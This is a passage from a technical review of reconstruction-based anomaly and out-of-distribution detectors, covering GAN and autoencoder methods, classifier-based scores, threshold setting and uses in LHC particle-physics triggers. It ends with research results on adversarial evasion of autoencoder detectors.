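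The choice of distance mattered even within the same feature space. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, mean squared error gave an average AUROC of 0.864. On the same reconstructions, measuring the angle between original and restored features at each stage and averaging over the five stages gave 0.972. Part of the gain may come from weighting the stages equally. The last stage supplies 448 of the 720 feature values, so it would account for 62% of the squared error if all errors were equally large, but it counts for only a fifth of the averaged angle.

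### Reconstruction without a generator

*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ClaFR, which needs only the classifier, not a generative model or training data. The classifier's last layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix W to get the logits. ClaFR uses a singular value decomposition of W to find the directions in feature space that most affect the logits, and keeps enough of them to cover about 90% of the sum of the singular values. It then scales an input's features to length 1 and reconstructs them by projecting them onto the directions it kept.

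Suppose there are three features and the classifier uses only the first two axes. The projection leaves the features (0.8, 0.6, 0) unchanged, so the reconstruction error is 0. It turns (0.6, 0, 0.8) into (0.6, 0, 0), with an error of 0.8. Because the feature vector z has length 1, the squared error and the squared length of the projection add up to 1, so ClaFR can use the length of the projection as its score. A short projection means that much of the input's representation lies in directions the classifier does not use.

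With ImageNet as normal data and a ResNet-50, ClaFR's AUROC averaged 0.893 over five sets of anomalies, while the best of ten other methods reached 0.870. On the smaller datasets, ClaFR's lead was under 0.01. Its 0.893 doesn't show that it beats DDR, which scored 0.847, because the two studies used mostly different anomalies. Even on ImageNet-O, which both studies used, the standard baseline (the classifier's highest class probability) had an AUROC of 0.623 in one and 0.286 in the other, although both used a ResNet-50.

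The most recent method of this kind, RecOE, adds a collection of outliers to the normal training images to stand in for the unknown anomalies (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*). It learns two sets of directions in feature space, one that reconstructs normal features well and one that reconstructs the outliers' features well. It penalises each set for reconstructing the other group's features with an error below a chosen margin, whereas ordinary training does not directly enforce poor reconstruction of anomalies. It adjusts the classifier's own layers at the same time.

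RecOE scores an input by its error under the outlier directions minus its error under the normal ones, so normal inputs should score high. A normal input with an error of 0.6 under the outlier directions and 0.1 under the normal ones scores 0.5. An input resembling the outliers, with errors of 0.2 and 0.5, scores −0.3. But an input unlike either group might have an error of 0.7 under both and score 0, between the other two, even though its error under the normal directions is the largest of the three. How well RecOE handles such inputs depends on how wide a range of inputs its outliers cover. Shen and colleagues report significant gains over strong recent methods on several benchmarks, but comparisons with detectors trained only on normal data are unequal because RecOE also uses outliers.

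### Likelihoods in a feature space

Anomalies can also be detected by estimating the density of normal data directly and flagging inputs where it is low. This idea is older than reconstruction, but on pixels it has the same problem as reconstruction error. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 usually assigned a higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so its likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.180 with SVHN as anomalies.

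Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked whether likelihoods detect anomalies poorly in themselves or only when computed on pixels. They trained a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18 classifier instead of on images, and computed the likelihood of each input's features. The AUROC was 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as anomalies, and 0.731 with the roles reversed. The pixel-based likelihoods in the study by Liu and colleagues gave 0.520 and 0.495 on the same pairs. The gap reflects more than the change from pixels to features, because the classifier had learned from class labels, which the pixel model did not use.

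Their theoretical argument for why the space should matter starts from the best possible ranking of inputs, which orders them by the density of anomalies divided by the density of normal data, p(x). If anomalies are spread evenly over the space, their density is a constant c, so the ratio is c/p(x) and flagging the inputs with the lowest p(x) is optimal. This condition fails in pixel space, because images drawn evenly from all possible pixel values look like television static, unlike the anomalies that detectors are meant to find.

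A density also depends on the coordinates used. Suppose the density of normal data on a line is 0.4 at point A and 0.1 at point B. If new coordinates stretch the line eightfold around A and leave it unchanged around B, the density at A falls to 0.05. B now appears more normal than A, although the data have not changed. A network's features are in effect a drastic change of coordinates, and good features place anomalies where the density of normal data is low. Järve and colleagues suspect that a suitable transformation always exists, but they leave the question open.

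### Where this leaves GAN detectors

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a useful pair for comparing these approaches because both contain small photographs of everyday objects and simple statistics do not separate them. The results come from three studies that used different networks, so small differences in the figures mean little.

| Detector | Knowledge beyond unlabelled normal images | What it reconstructs | AUROC |
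|---|---|---|---|
| AnoGAN | None | Images | 0.518 |
| LMD with pixel error | None | Images | 0.548 |
| LMD with LPIPS | Pretrained network | Images | 0.607 |
| LMD with SimCLRv2 distance | Pretrained network | Images | 0.713 |
| Mahalanobis distance in SimCLRv2 features | Pretrained network | Nothing | 0.806 |
| Likelihood of classifier features | Class labels | Nothing | 0.869 |
| Classifier's highest class probability | Class labels | Nothing | 0.915 |
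| ClaFR | Class labels | Features | 0.936 |

Detectors that use more knowledge from outside their unlabelled normal images have higher AUROCs. Whether they reconstruct anything seems to matter much less. A classifier's confidence, which takes no extra computation, has a higher AUROC than every detector in the table that reconstructs images.

This comparison puts AnoGAN at a disadvantage, because Schlegl and colleagues designed it for a setting with no class labels and with images very unlike ImageNet's. But GAN detectors also do not stand out among methods that use equally little prior information. Over the 12 dataset pairs that Liu and colleagues tested, the average AUROC was 0.658 for AnoGAN, 0.651 for a plain autoencoder with pixel error, and 0.907 for LMD with LPIPS.

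Researchers have largely stopped including GANs in such comparisons. Fang and colleagues' ImageNet tests include none, and neither does Yang and colleagues' comparison of generative detectors on CIFAR-10. GANs still appear as components, like the StyleGAN generator in SR-OOD, and as baselines, like f-AnoGAN in the 2025 tests on microscope images.

GAN detectors still have an advantage in speed. Graham and colleagues' detector needs 5,050 passes through its network to make all 100 reconstructions of one image, while ALAD needs a few passes through small networks and processed about 3,000 CIFAR-10 images a second in its own timing test. The advantage is smaller over detectors that reconstruct pretrained features, which process about 1,000 images a second. It disappears in practice against ClaFR, which adds one small matrix multiplication to a classifier that is already running.

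## Which unfamiliar inputs are reconstructed too well to be caught?

Reconstruction-based detection fails completely when the model returns an almost exact copy of an anomaly, and a better distance cannot help. The networks in these detectors can magnify the difference between two inputs only up to a limit. If that limit is K, then

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x̂‖

If a feature extractor has Lipschitz constant K, the feature distance between an input and its reconstruction is at most K times their pixel distance. With K = 5, an anomaly 0.02 from its reconstruction in pixel space has a feature distance of at most 0.1. This bound holds for an ordinary discriminator, for ALAD's discriminator of pairs and for a pretrained network. Features with a large K may magnify the anomaly's small error, but they may also magnify the errors of normal inputs, and an anomaly that is reconstructed exactly always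 scores zero. GANomaly is an exception to the bound only because it uses different encoders for the input and the reconstruction.

Training only on normal data does not guarantee that a model will reconstruct anomalies poorly. *Spot The Odd One Out* (Dehghanian, Saravani and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of ALAD and the models before it. Ideally, according to *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), the reconstruction error would rise as the density of the training data falls.

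### Anomalies that come back looking normal

Zenati and colleagues examined two tasks on which ALAD did badly. On SVHN, with 3 as the normal digit, the model reconstructed other digits fairly well, possibly because digits such as 2 and 5 look like a 3. On CIFAR-10, with cars as the normal class, it reconstructed trucks and ships fairly well. In both tasks, the reconstructed anomalies tended to look like the normal class, so a truck was reconstructed as something like a car.

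*Regularized Cycle Consistent Generative Adversarial Network for Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Soltani Bozchalooi and Darve, 2020) reports ALAD's AUROC for each CIFAR-10 class, including 0.457 with cars as normal data and 0.432 with trucks, both worse than chance.

These reconstructions look like cars, so a distance sensitive to the differences between trucks and cars would still have given a large error. The missed detections therefore come from ALAD's features as well as its reconstructions. A truck on a road has much the same outline and background as a car on a road, and the difference between the truck and its reconstruction may be no larger than the usual error on a car.

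Measuring reconstruction error with a different distance may help detect such inputs. In *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of thirty detectors on medical images, a plain autoencoder scored by pixel error reached an AUROC of only 0.368 on a set of microscope images of tissue. An autoencoder of the same size, trained and scored with the features of a pretrained network, reached 0.761. Because the training changed along with the score, some of the gain may come from different reconstructions.

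The adversarial autoencoder tested by Schlegl and colleagues adapted too readily to diseased images, which was probably closer to true copying. At its best threshold, it caught 70% of the patches with retinal fluid, nearly as many as AnoGAN, but it wrongly flagged 33% of the other patches, about three times as many as AnoGAN did.

### Why a model can reconstruct what it has never seen

Anomalies that share parts with normal data may be reconstructed too well to be caught. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, point out that a model may learn local patterns, such as edges, and use them to reconstruct an anomaly. An autoencoder they trained only on handwritten 5s could reconstruct a 9. They also blame "too strong" decoders, which turn even an unusual latent vector into an accurate image.

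Too much latent capacity may also let a model reconstruct unfamiliar inputs too well, but shortening the latent vector does not reliably improve detection. In the *MedIAnomaly* tests, reducing it from 16 numbers to 4 raised the AUROC on three of seven datasets, including one of chest X-rays (from 0.675 to 0.729), and lowered it on the other four, including one of brain tumours (from 0.859 to 0.708).

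Even with a very short latent vector, a model can reconstruct anomalies well. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct points arbitrarily far from the training data. Suppose the normal data are pairs of numbers scattered closely around the diagonal between (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the model keeps one latent number, the position along the diagonal. It reconstructs the normal point (1.1, 0.9) as (1, 1), with a small error. The point (100, 100) lies exactly on the diagonal, so its error is zero and it appears more normal than (1.1, 0.9).

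Nonlinear networks can behave the same way. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Far enough outside the training data, moving further no longer switches units on or off, so the network becomes linear there and extrapolates. Sigmoid units flatten out and mostly avoid this, but in the experiments of Bouman and Heskes, a sigmoid network trained on two separate clusters gave low reconstruction errors in part of the gap between them.

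Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with two latent numbers on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They searched the latent space for points that decoded to images the model reconstructed suspiciously well. One such image resembled no digit, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Because they searched for these images deliberately, the result doesn't show how often natural anomalies would be reconstructed this well. The weak spots varied with the random seed and the choice of digits, and some vanished from one training epoch to the next. A developer without anomalies to test on could easily miss them.

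GAN training partly protects against this, because the discriminator penalises unrealistic images made from typical latent vectors. But it rarely tests the generator on improbable latent vectors, and nothing prevents the encoder from mapping an anomaly to one. Dehghanian and colleagues similarly describe how an anomaly may land on a point of the latent space that training never covered.

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, explain geometrically why a model reconstructs mixtures of its normal classes. Suppose one normal class lies along the x-axis of a three-dimensional space and another along the y-axis. A linear model that reconstructs both must reconstruct the whole plane through them. The point (1, 1, 0) belongs to neither class but gets an error of 0, although it is 1 away from both axes. They call this join blindness. The point (1,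 0, 1) lies outside the plane and gets an error of 1. Only a nonlinear model can reproduce the two axes without the plane, and reconstruction training does not push it to do so.

A model with too little capacity keeps only what the normal classes have in common and reconstructs normal inputs badly. Shortening the latent vector can therefore hurt detection. In one test on the digits 4, 5 and 7, lengthening the vector from 2 numbers to 9 raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893.

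### Rebuilding only from stored prototypes

Gong and colleagues' remedy, MemAE, gives the decoder a mixture of N stored latent vectors instead of the encoder's output. The model learns these vectors from normal data along with its other weights.

1. The encoder maps the input to a latent vector z.
2. The model computes the cosine similarity between z and every stored vector, and turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1.
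3. It sets every weight below a threshold to zero and rescales the rest. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.25, the first two survive and become 0.57 and 0.43.
4. It adds up the stored vectors, multiplied by their weights, and the decoder turns the sum into the reconstruction.

The anomaly score is the squared pixel error. A MemAE trained on 5s, when given a 9, produced a 5 similar in shape to the 9.

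The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the mixture always lies among the stored vectors. This prevents the extrapolation that Bouman and Heskes found, but a mixture can still fall in a gap between two normal classes. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated mixture of many vectors may reconstruct an anomaly, so they added the threshold. They recommend setting it between 1/N and 3/N, but even at 3/N, up to 166 of the 500 vectors they used for CIFAR-10 can remain in the mixture. The training loss also has a term that favours mixtures of few vectors, but it applies only to normal data.

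The table compares MemAE with a plain autoencoder that has the same encoder and decoder, and with a version of MemAE without the threshold and the extra loss term. The KDD99 figures are F1 scores, and the rest are AUROCs.

| Data | Plain autoencoder | Memory only | Full MemAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Surveillance video (UCSD-Ped2) | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
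| Surveillance video (ShanghaiTech) | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.712 |
| KDD99 | 0.934 | 0.936 | 0.964 |

The full model improved every result, but CIFAR-10 remained close to chance. The improvement did not carry over to the medical images in *MedIAnomaly*, where MemAE beat the plain autoencoder on four of seven datasets, by 0.03 at most, and lost on three. On one set of brain scans, its AUROC was 0.639, with a spread of 0.077 over three runs, against 0.826 for the plain autoencoder. Bouman and Heskes add that the memory severely reduces the model's ability to reconstruct and complicates training.

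MemAE relies on the assumption that no mixture of normal prototypes resembles the anomaly. This is reasonable for a bicycle on a pavement full of pedestrians, but less so for a truck among cars. If the encoder maps the truck to a latent vector close to a car's, the model retrieves car prototypes, and the reconstruction error may be no larger than for a car.

### Training against noise

Dehghanian and colleagues' detector, RCALAD, adds random noise to ALAD's training, an idea that Yang, Soltani Bozchalooi and Darve had introduced in RCGAN. Each training step draws noise with the same dimensions as a real input, and the encoder gives it a latent vector. The discriminator D_xz then learns to reject the pair:

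E[log(1 − D_xz(x, E(x)))], averaged over noise samples x

Dehghanian and colleagues intend this term to force reconstructions towards normal data, but it does not do so directly because it never computes the reconstruction G(E(x)) of a noise sample. It affects the generator only through what D_xz learns.

The theory behind RCGAN describes this indirect effect. Let q be the distribution of normal data and t the distribution of noise. For any given encoder, the optimal generator produces each kind of input with probability max(0, βq − t), where β makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three kinds of normal input, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise falls equally on all three. Then β is about 1.85, and the generator produces the first two kinds with probabilities of about 0.78 and 0.22 and never produces the rarest.

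This guarantees less than it seems to, because an ordinary GAN's optimal generator also produces nothing where normal data never occur. The noise changes the optimum only where normal data occur, and there it stops the generator from producing rare normal inputs and any anomalies that resemble them. The RCGAN researchers concede that this can cause mistakes when training data are plentiful and the anomalies lie far from the normal data. They intended the method for small or noisy datasets.

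RCALAD also adds a discriminator, D_xxzz, which receives an input, its reconstruction and the latent vectors of both. Dehghanian and colleagues tested the two additions separately, using F1 for tabular data and AUROC for images.

| Data | ALAD | With noise | With D_xxzz | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 0.222 | 0.443 | 0.523 | 0.526 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.515 | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.606 |
| KDD99 | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.958 | 0.954 |
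| CIFAR-10 | 0.593 | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.657 |
| SVHN | 0.573 | 0.568 | 0.576 | 0.577 |

Used on its own, noise helped most on Thyroid, which has only six columns, so random points can cover much of the space around the normal data. The gain of 0.049 on CIFAR-10 is surprising, because random pixels should teach the discriminator little about trucks. Noise did not help on SVHN.

The full model improved the scores on the tasks in ALAD's error analysis, but the scores are still poor. With cars as normal data, the AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.572, and with the digit 3 it rose from 0.538 to 0.558.

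RCALAD's reconstructions seem to matter more than its choice of distance. Scored by plain L1, they gave an AUROC of 0.634 on CIFAR-10, higher than that of any of the four scores that Zenati and colleagues computed from ALAD's reconstructions. The best feature distance raised the AUROC to 0.657. On Arrhythmia, the output of D_xx had an F1 of 0.576 and its feature distance 0.242, the reverse of the order Zenati and colleagues found. However, every F1 in that comparison corresponds to catching a whole number of the 32 anomalies (19 and 8 for these two scores). Averages over ten runs would rarely all do that, so the figures probably come from single runs.

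### Training against damaged copies of normal data

Yamaç and colleagues state the demand for poor reconstruction more directly, in a method called Push and Pull. They damage a normal input s to get s̃, for instance by blurring it or adding noise, and feed s̃ to the model. If ŝ is the output, the added loss is

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α · d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

where d is a distance and α sets how strict the second term is. Suppose the input is a single pixel of 0.40, the damaged version is 0.60 and α is 1. A model that copies 0.60 pays 0.2 for missing the original and another 0.2 for staying too close to the damaged version. A model that returns 0.40 pays nothing.

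An ordinary variational autoencoder reconstructed strongly blurred photographs with a squared error almost nine times smaller than for sharp ones, so its AUROC on blur was 0.133. Push and Pull worked well on photographs with reduced quality. Its AUROC over all sixteen tests was 0.929, compared with 0.504 for a plain autoencoder, which is little better than chance. Its training included artificial blur and noise but no rain or underwater images, and its AUROCs on those were 0.946 and 0.967.

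The benefit was smaller on objects. The mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.713, or 0.717 with a second model trained in the latent space of the first. On Arrhythmia, the two versions reached F1 scores of 0.677 and 0.708. ALAD scored 0.593 on CIFAR-10 and 0.515 on Arrhythmia, but Yamaç and colleagues used known anomalies to decide when to stop training. Their guarantee covers only the kinds of damage sampled in training, so the method assumes that real anomalies differ from normal data in similar directions.

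### Visible differences that the features miss

A feature distance can also fail when the reconstruction is visibly wrong. In the experiment with the digits 4, 5 and 7, Yamaç and colleagues measured the error in the image and in the latent space. An 8 had a large image error but a small latent error, because the encoder had already given it a latent vector close to that of a 5. A score based on the latent vectors alone would therefore miss the mismatch. For a 1, the image error was small and the latent error was large.

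A discriminator's features can miss anomalies in a similar way. If no healthy scan contains a certain kind of bright spot and the generator never draws one, nothing in training pushes the discriminator to develop a feature that responds to it. A scan with the spot and its reconstruction without it may then have nearly the same features, although a pixel residual would show the spot clearly.

Pretrained features can lose relevant detail too. In *MedIAnomaly*, the autoencoder that used them beat the plain autoencoder on six of the seven datasets, but on photographs of skin lesions its AUROC was 0.684, against 0.745 for the plain one.

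Fixing the reconstructions may even make this blindness worse. Yamaç and colleagues predict that as a model's latent space becomes more compact, anomalies move closer to the normal classes and become harder to separate by comparing latent vectors. All four of their measures of the gap between anomalies and normal data shrank in all 16 versions they trained with Push and Pull. Such a model reconstructs anomalies as normal-looking images, which increases the error in pixel space, but it does this partly by discarding what made the inputs anomalous.

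## Can such a detector warn a deployed model of inputs it was not trained for?

A machine-learning model returns an answer for any input in the right format, however little it resembles the training data. Developers can therefore train an anomaly detector on the same data as the model and have it score every input. Inputs that score below a threshold go to the model, and the rest go to a person or to a fallback, such as a simpler rule or a refusal to answer. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a diagnostic system that receives a scan of a disease absent from its training set. The system may misdiagnose the disease, but if a detector flags the scan, a doctor can take over.

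Such a detector estimates whether an input is familiar, not whether the model's answer is right. Suppose a model has learned to tell cats from dogs in daylight photographs. If it labels a daylight photograph of a fluffy cat as a dog, even a perfect detector will not flag the error, because the input is familiar. A perfect detector would flag an infrared photograph of a cat even if the model labels it correctly. It would also flag a photograph of a fox, which the model must get wrong because it has no correct label to give. Accuracy tests on held-out photographs would reveal errors like the one on the fluffy cat, so a detector can supplement those tests but not replace them.

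### Setting the threshold

A developer can set the threshold without any anomalies.

1. Hold back some normal inputs, say 1,000, from the detector's training.
2. Score them and sort the scores.
3. Place the threshold so that it flags the 50 highest.

The detector's threshold can be set to accept 95% of held-out normal inputs, the share Wang and colleagues give as an example in their ClaFR paper. The inputs have to be held out because a model often reconstructs its training data better than new normal data, so a threshold based on training scores would flag too many inputs in use.

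The number of held-out inputs limits how strict the threshold can be. With 1,000 inputs, a false-alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. For a rate of one in 1,000, the highest score would determine the threshold, so one odd image could move it a long way.

This procedure controls false alarms but not missed anomalies. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how many anomalies detectors miss when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images. With ImageNet as normal data and a ResNet-50 as the classifier, a detector based on the highest class probability missed 69% of the anomalies, and their method missed 36%.

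### How many alarms are real

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, and that the detector catches 90% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal inputs. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are anomalies and 99,900 are normal. The detector flags 90 of the anomalies and 4,995 of the normal inputs, so only about 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms are correct.

The ratio of the two rates, 90% / 5% = 18, is the positive likelihood ratio. An alarm multiplies the odds that an input is an anomaly by this ratio, raising them from 1:999 to 18:999. For half of the alarms to be real, the ratio would have to be 999, so a detector that still caught 90% of anomalies could flag only about one normal input in 1,100.

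Whether a precision of 1.8% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A reviewer who checks all 5,085 flagged inputs will find 90 anomalies, compared with about five in a random sample of the same size. But there will be about 55 false alarms for every real one, and the reviewer may stop taking alarms seriously. If a flagged input only triggers a second photograph or a slower model, a 5% false-alarm rate may be acceptable.

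### Scores from the protected classifier

If the protected model is a classifier, its own outputs and features can supply the anomaly score, and no generator is necessary. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists three standard scores of this kind among its baselines:

- Softmax confidence is the highest class probability. A low value suggests an anomaly.
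- Energy, which DDR also uses, is log Σ exp(zᵢ) over the logits. A low value again suggests an anomaly. Logits of (10, 7) and (3, 0) both give a highest probability of 0.95, but their energies are about 10.05 and 3.05, so energy keeps information that softmax confidence discards.
- The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input's features, in the classifier's last hidden layer, to the closest features of training data. A large distance suggests an anomaly.

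OpenOOD, a common benchmark, divides anomalies into near ones, which resemble the normal data, and far ones. When CIFAR-10 is the normal data, the near anomalies are other small photographs of objects, and the far ones are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The AUROCs in the table are those Mondal and colleagues report, except the figure for softmax confidence on near anomalies with CIFAR-100 as normal data, which comes from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026). The last column shows Mondal and colleagues' own method, which reshapes the classifier's features before computing the energy.

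| Normal data | Anomalies | Softmax confidence | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Reshaped features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.906 | 0.895 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.802 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.824 | 0.805 |
| ImageNet | Near | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.711 | 0.782 |
| ImageNet | Far | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.962 |

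No score is best in every test. Reshaping the features helped most on ImageNet, but Mondal and colleagues tuned its seven parameters on known anomalies, as the benchmark allows. For ImageNet, these anomalies came from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of one of the far test sets.

The performance of nearest-neighbour distance drops most on near anomalies from ImageNet. Liu, Wu and colleagues explain that a new class from the same kind of photograph tends to be close to the training data in feature space. They also found that some training images have extreme features, which can be closer to anomalies than to other normal images. They therefore limited how far each stored feature could be from its average. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, this reduced the share of missed near anomalies by 5.65 percentage points.

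Their near anomalies came from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. Mondal and colleagues classify the same collection as far anomalies, although both groups follow OpenOOD. Different papers' results on "near" anomalies may therefore come from different tests.

None of the detectors in Mondal and colleagues' comparison reconstructs images. The one GAN method, OpenGAN, uses a discriminator's output as its score and came last of 22 methods on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 0.543.

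*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) compared diffusion reconstruction with classifier-based scores. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the diffusion detector of Graham and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.753, against 0.826 for softmax confidence and 0.819 for energy. With ImageNet as normal data, softmax confidence and energy fell to about 0.50, and diffusion reconstruction matched or beat several classifier-based scores. But the anomalies included ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen to fool a classifier, and this put the classifier-based scores at a disadvantage.

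These results favour trying the classifier's own features first when a good classifier exists. The case for reconstruction is stronger when there are no classes to learn, as in some searches for new physics.

### Rediscovering the top quark

At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, physicists usually search proton collisions for signs of a particular hypothetical particle, so they could miss one that nobody has proposed. In *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection on CMS Open Data*, Knapp, Cerri and colleagues (2020) tried using ALAD to find such particles, with collisions explained by known physics as the normal data.

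ALAD was first trained on about 3.4 million simulated collisions, each described by 21 physical quantities, and tested on simulations of four hypothetical particles. It clearly beat an earlier variational autoencoder on one of the four and performed about as well on the others. Its architecture had been tuned on the same four particles, so this comparison probably favors it somewhat.

They scored collisions by the L1 distance and report that ALAD's other three scores, including the feature distance, would have given similar results. They had standardised the continuous columns to unit variance, so the similar results fit the explanation that ALAD's features helped on raw medical records mainly by correcting for differences in scale between columns.

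Knapp and colleagues then used real data that CMS, one of the LHC's large detectors, had recorded in 2012, and pretended that nobody had discovered the top quark. They kept collisions with an isolated electron or muon and at least two jets, which are sprays of particles from quarks or gluons. About 4% of these collisions produced a pair of top quarks.

1. They trained ALAD on the whole dataset, top quarks included, and relied on the rarity of top quarks to keep the model from learning them well.
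2. They set the threshold to flag about one collision in 1,000. In simulations, this raised the ratio of top-quark pairs to background by a factor of 20. Starting from 4%, it would make nearly half of the flagged collisions real anomalies.
3. For several physical quantities, they compared the share of collisions flagged at each value with the share in simulations of known processes. The real data had an excess of flagged collisions with many jets, often from bottom quarks.
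4. They kept only flagged collisions with at least six jets, of which at least two came from bottom quarks. Simulations without top quarks predicted almost nothing there, but many collisions remained. Adding top quarks to the simulation restored the agreement.

Success meant isolating an almost pure sample of an "unknown" process and identifying its main features. ALAD only enriched the sample, and physicists did the rest by comparing the flagged collisions with simulations. They also knew what they would find, which may have influenced their choice of cuts. Knapp and colleagues warn that a detector fault could produce anomalies too, and suggest checking whether anomalies cluster in particular data-taking periods.

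### ALAD in the Dark Machines challenge

Aarrestad, van Beekveld and colleagues (2021), in *The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge*, organised a larger test with more than a billion simulated collisions. Participants trained 16 kinds of method, in more than 1,000 variants, on known physics alone. The organisers measured how much each detector would improve the statistical significance of a new signal:

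improvement = (share of signal kept) / √(share of background kept)

A detector that keeps 10% of the signal and 0.01% of the background improves the signal's significance by a factor of 0.1 / √0.0001 = 10, so a signal of 0.5 standard deviations would become one of 5. A factor of 1 means no gain. For each signal, the organisers took a detector's best result over three thresholds and four selections of collisions.

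The ALAD entries covered six batch sizes, four latent lengths and four scores, which makes 96 variants. The table shows the median and largest improvement over all signals for two of the batch sizes.

| ALAD score | Median, batches of 500 | Largest, batches of 500 | Median, batches of 5,000 | Largest, batches of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 2.85 | 14.63 | 2.20 | 17.40 |
| L1 | 1.06 | 28.27 | 1.40 | 24.27 |
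| L2 | 0.91 | 21.49 | 1.21 | 20.73 |
| Logit | 1.04 | 38.17 | 1.06 | 36.94 |

The feature distance had at least one and a half times the median improvement of any other score, while the logit had the largest improvement on a single signal. The comparison is biased towards feature distance, because the organisers selected the two feature versions for having medians above 2 on these signals and added the other scores only for comparison. Choosing the best of 96 variants on known signals favours variants that did well by chance. Without this bias, the result would be some of the best evidence for feature distance in ALAD.

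The models were also tested on a second dataset, with signals that the participants did not know. Eight models had a median improvement above 2 on both datasets, and none was a version of ALAD. Aarrestad and colleagues suspect that the large searches over settings, including ALAD's, had overfitted to the first set of signals. On the first dataset, however, an ALAD model was the only one to catch some collisions from every signal at a threshold that kept one background collision in 1,000.

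All eight models that did well on both datasets map known physics to a fixed target, such as a constant vector, instead of relying on reconstruction. The organisers could not explain why this approach generalised better.

### Anomaly detectors in live use

Anomaly detectors now also run during data-taking at the LHC. The first stage of the CMS trigger, the system that decides which collisions to keep, cuts 40 million collisions a second to 100,000, taking at most 3.8 microseconds for each decision, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). Two detectors help make that decision. AXOL1TL uses a variational autoencoder on particles and jets that the trigger has already identified. CICADA uses a small network that predicts an autoencoder's anomaly score directly from energy deposits, without computing a reconstruction.

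Together they selected more than four billion collisions in 2024, as Vami (2026) reports in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*. The collisions that only they selected took up less than 1% of the trigger's total rate. Their thresholds depend on how many alarms are allowed. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) reports that CICADA selects about 150 collisions a second at its medium setting. A false alarm here uses only some storage and bandwidth, so a low share of real anomalies among the alarms is far more tolerable than in a clinic.

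Until 2025, AXOL1TL computed its score from its encoder alone. The fifth version uses the squared reconstruction error as its score (Giacalone, 2026, *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*). At the same alarm rate, it detected a larger share of most simulated signals than the fourth version did. It also has a new feature extractor, so the new score may not be the reason for the improvement.

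GELATO, the first anomaly trigger of the ATLAS experiment, includes a GAN in its first stage, where a discriminator sharpens a variational autoencoder's reconstructions during training. After training, only the encoder runs, because the trigger hardware has limited resources. The GAN therefore influences the score, but the trigger never measures a reconstruction error in pixels or features. Giacalone gives GELATO's rates as 1 collision a second in the first stage and 0.1 in the second, well below the targets of 500 and 10.

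CMS has also used reconstruction error to search stored data for unknown heavy particles that decay into two jets. A variational autoencoder reconstructs the particles in each jet, and the search keeps the 1% of collisions with the most anomalous jets. A fixed threshold would have favoured very energetic collisions because they are rare in the training data, so the physicists trained another network to set a threshold that varies with the combined mass of the two jets.

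In tests with simulated signals, this method and four others were more sensitive than a search without anomaly detection, but less sensitive than a search designed for the specific signal. None found a deviation of more than three standard deviations in the real data.

### Deliberate evasion

Attackers such as fraudsters or network intruders may try to choose inputs that evade a detector. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) tests autoencoder detectors, each trained on one handwritten digit, on images with small changes chosen to mislead them. The changes lowered the mean AUROC from 0.964 to 0.051, so the altered anomalies nearly always received lower anomaly scores than the normal images.

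Training on altered images raised the AUROC under attack to 0.357, and filtering noise out of the network's features raised it to 0.366, but both scores are still worse than chance. The researchers' own defence, which restricts the latent vector to the main directions of variation in normal data, reached 0.706. Its results ranged from 0.991 for the digit 1 to 0.443 for the digit 8, so some detectors remained unreliable.

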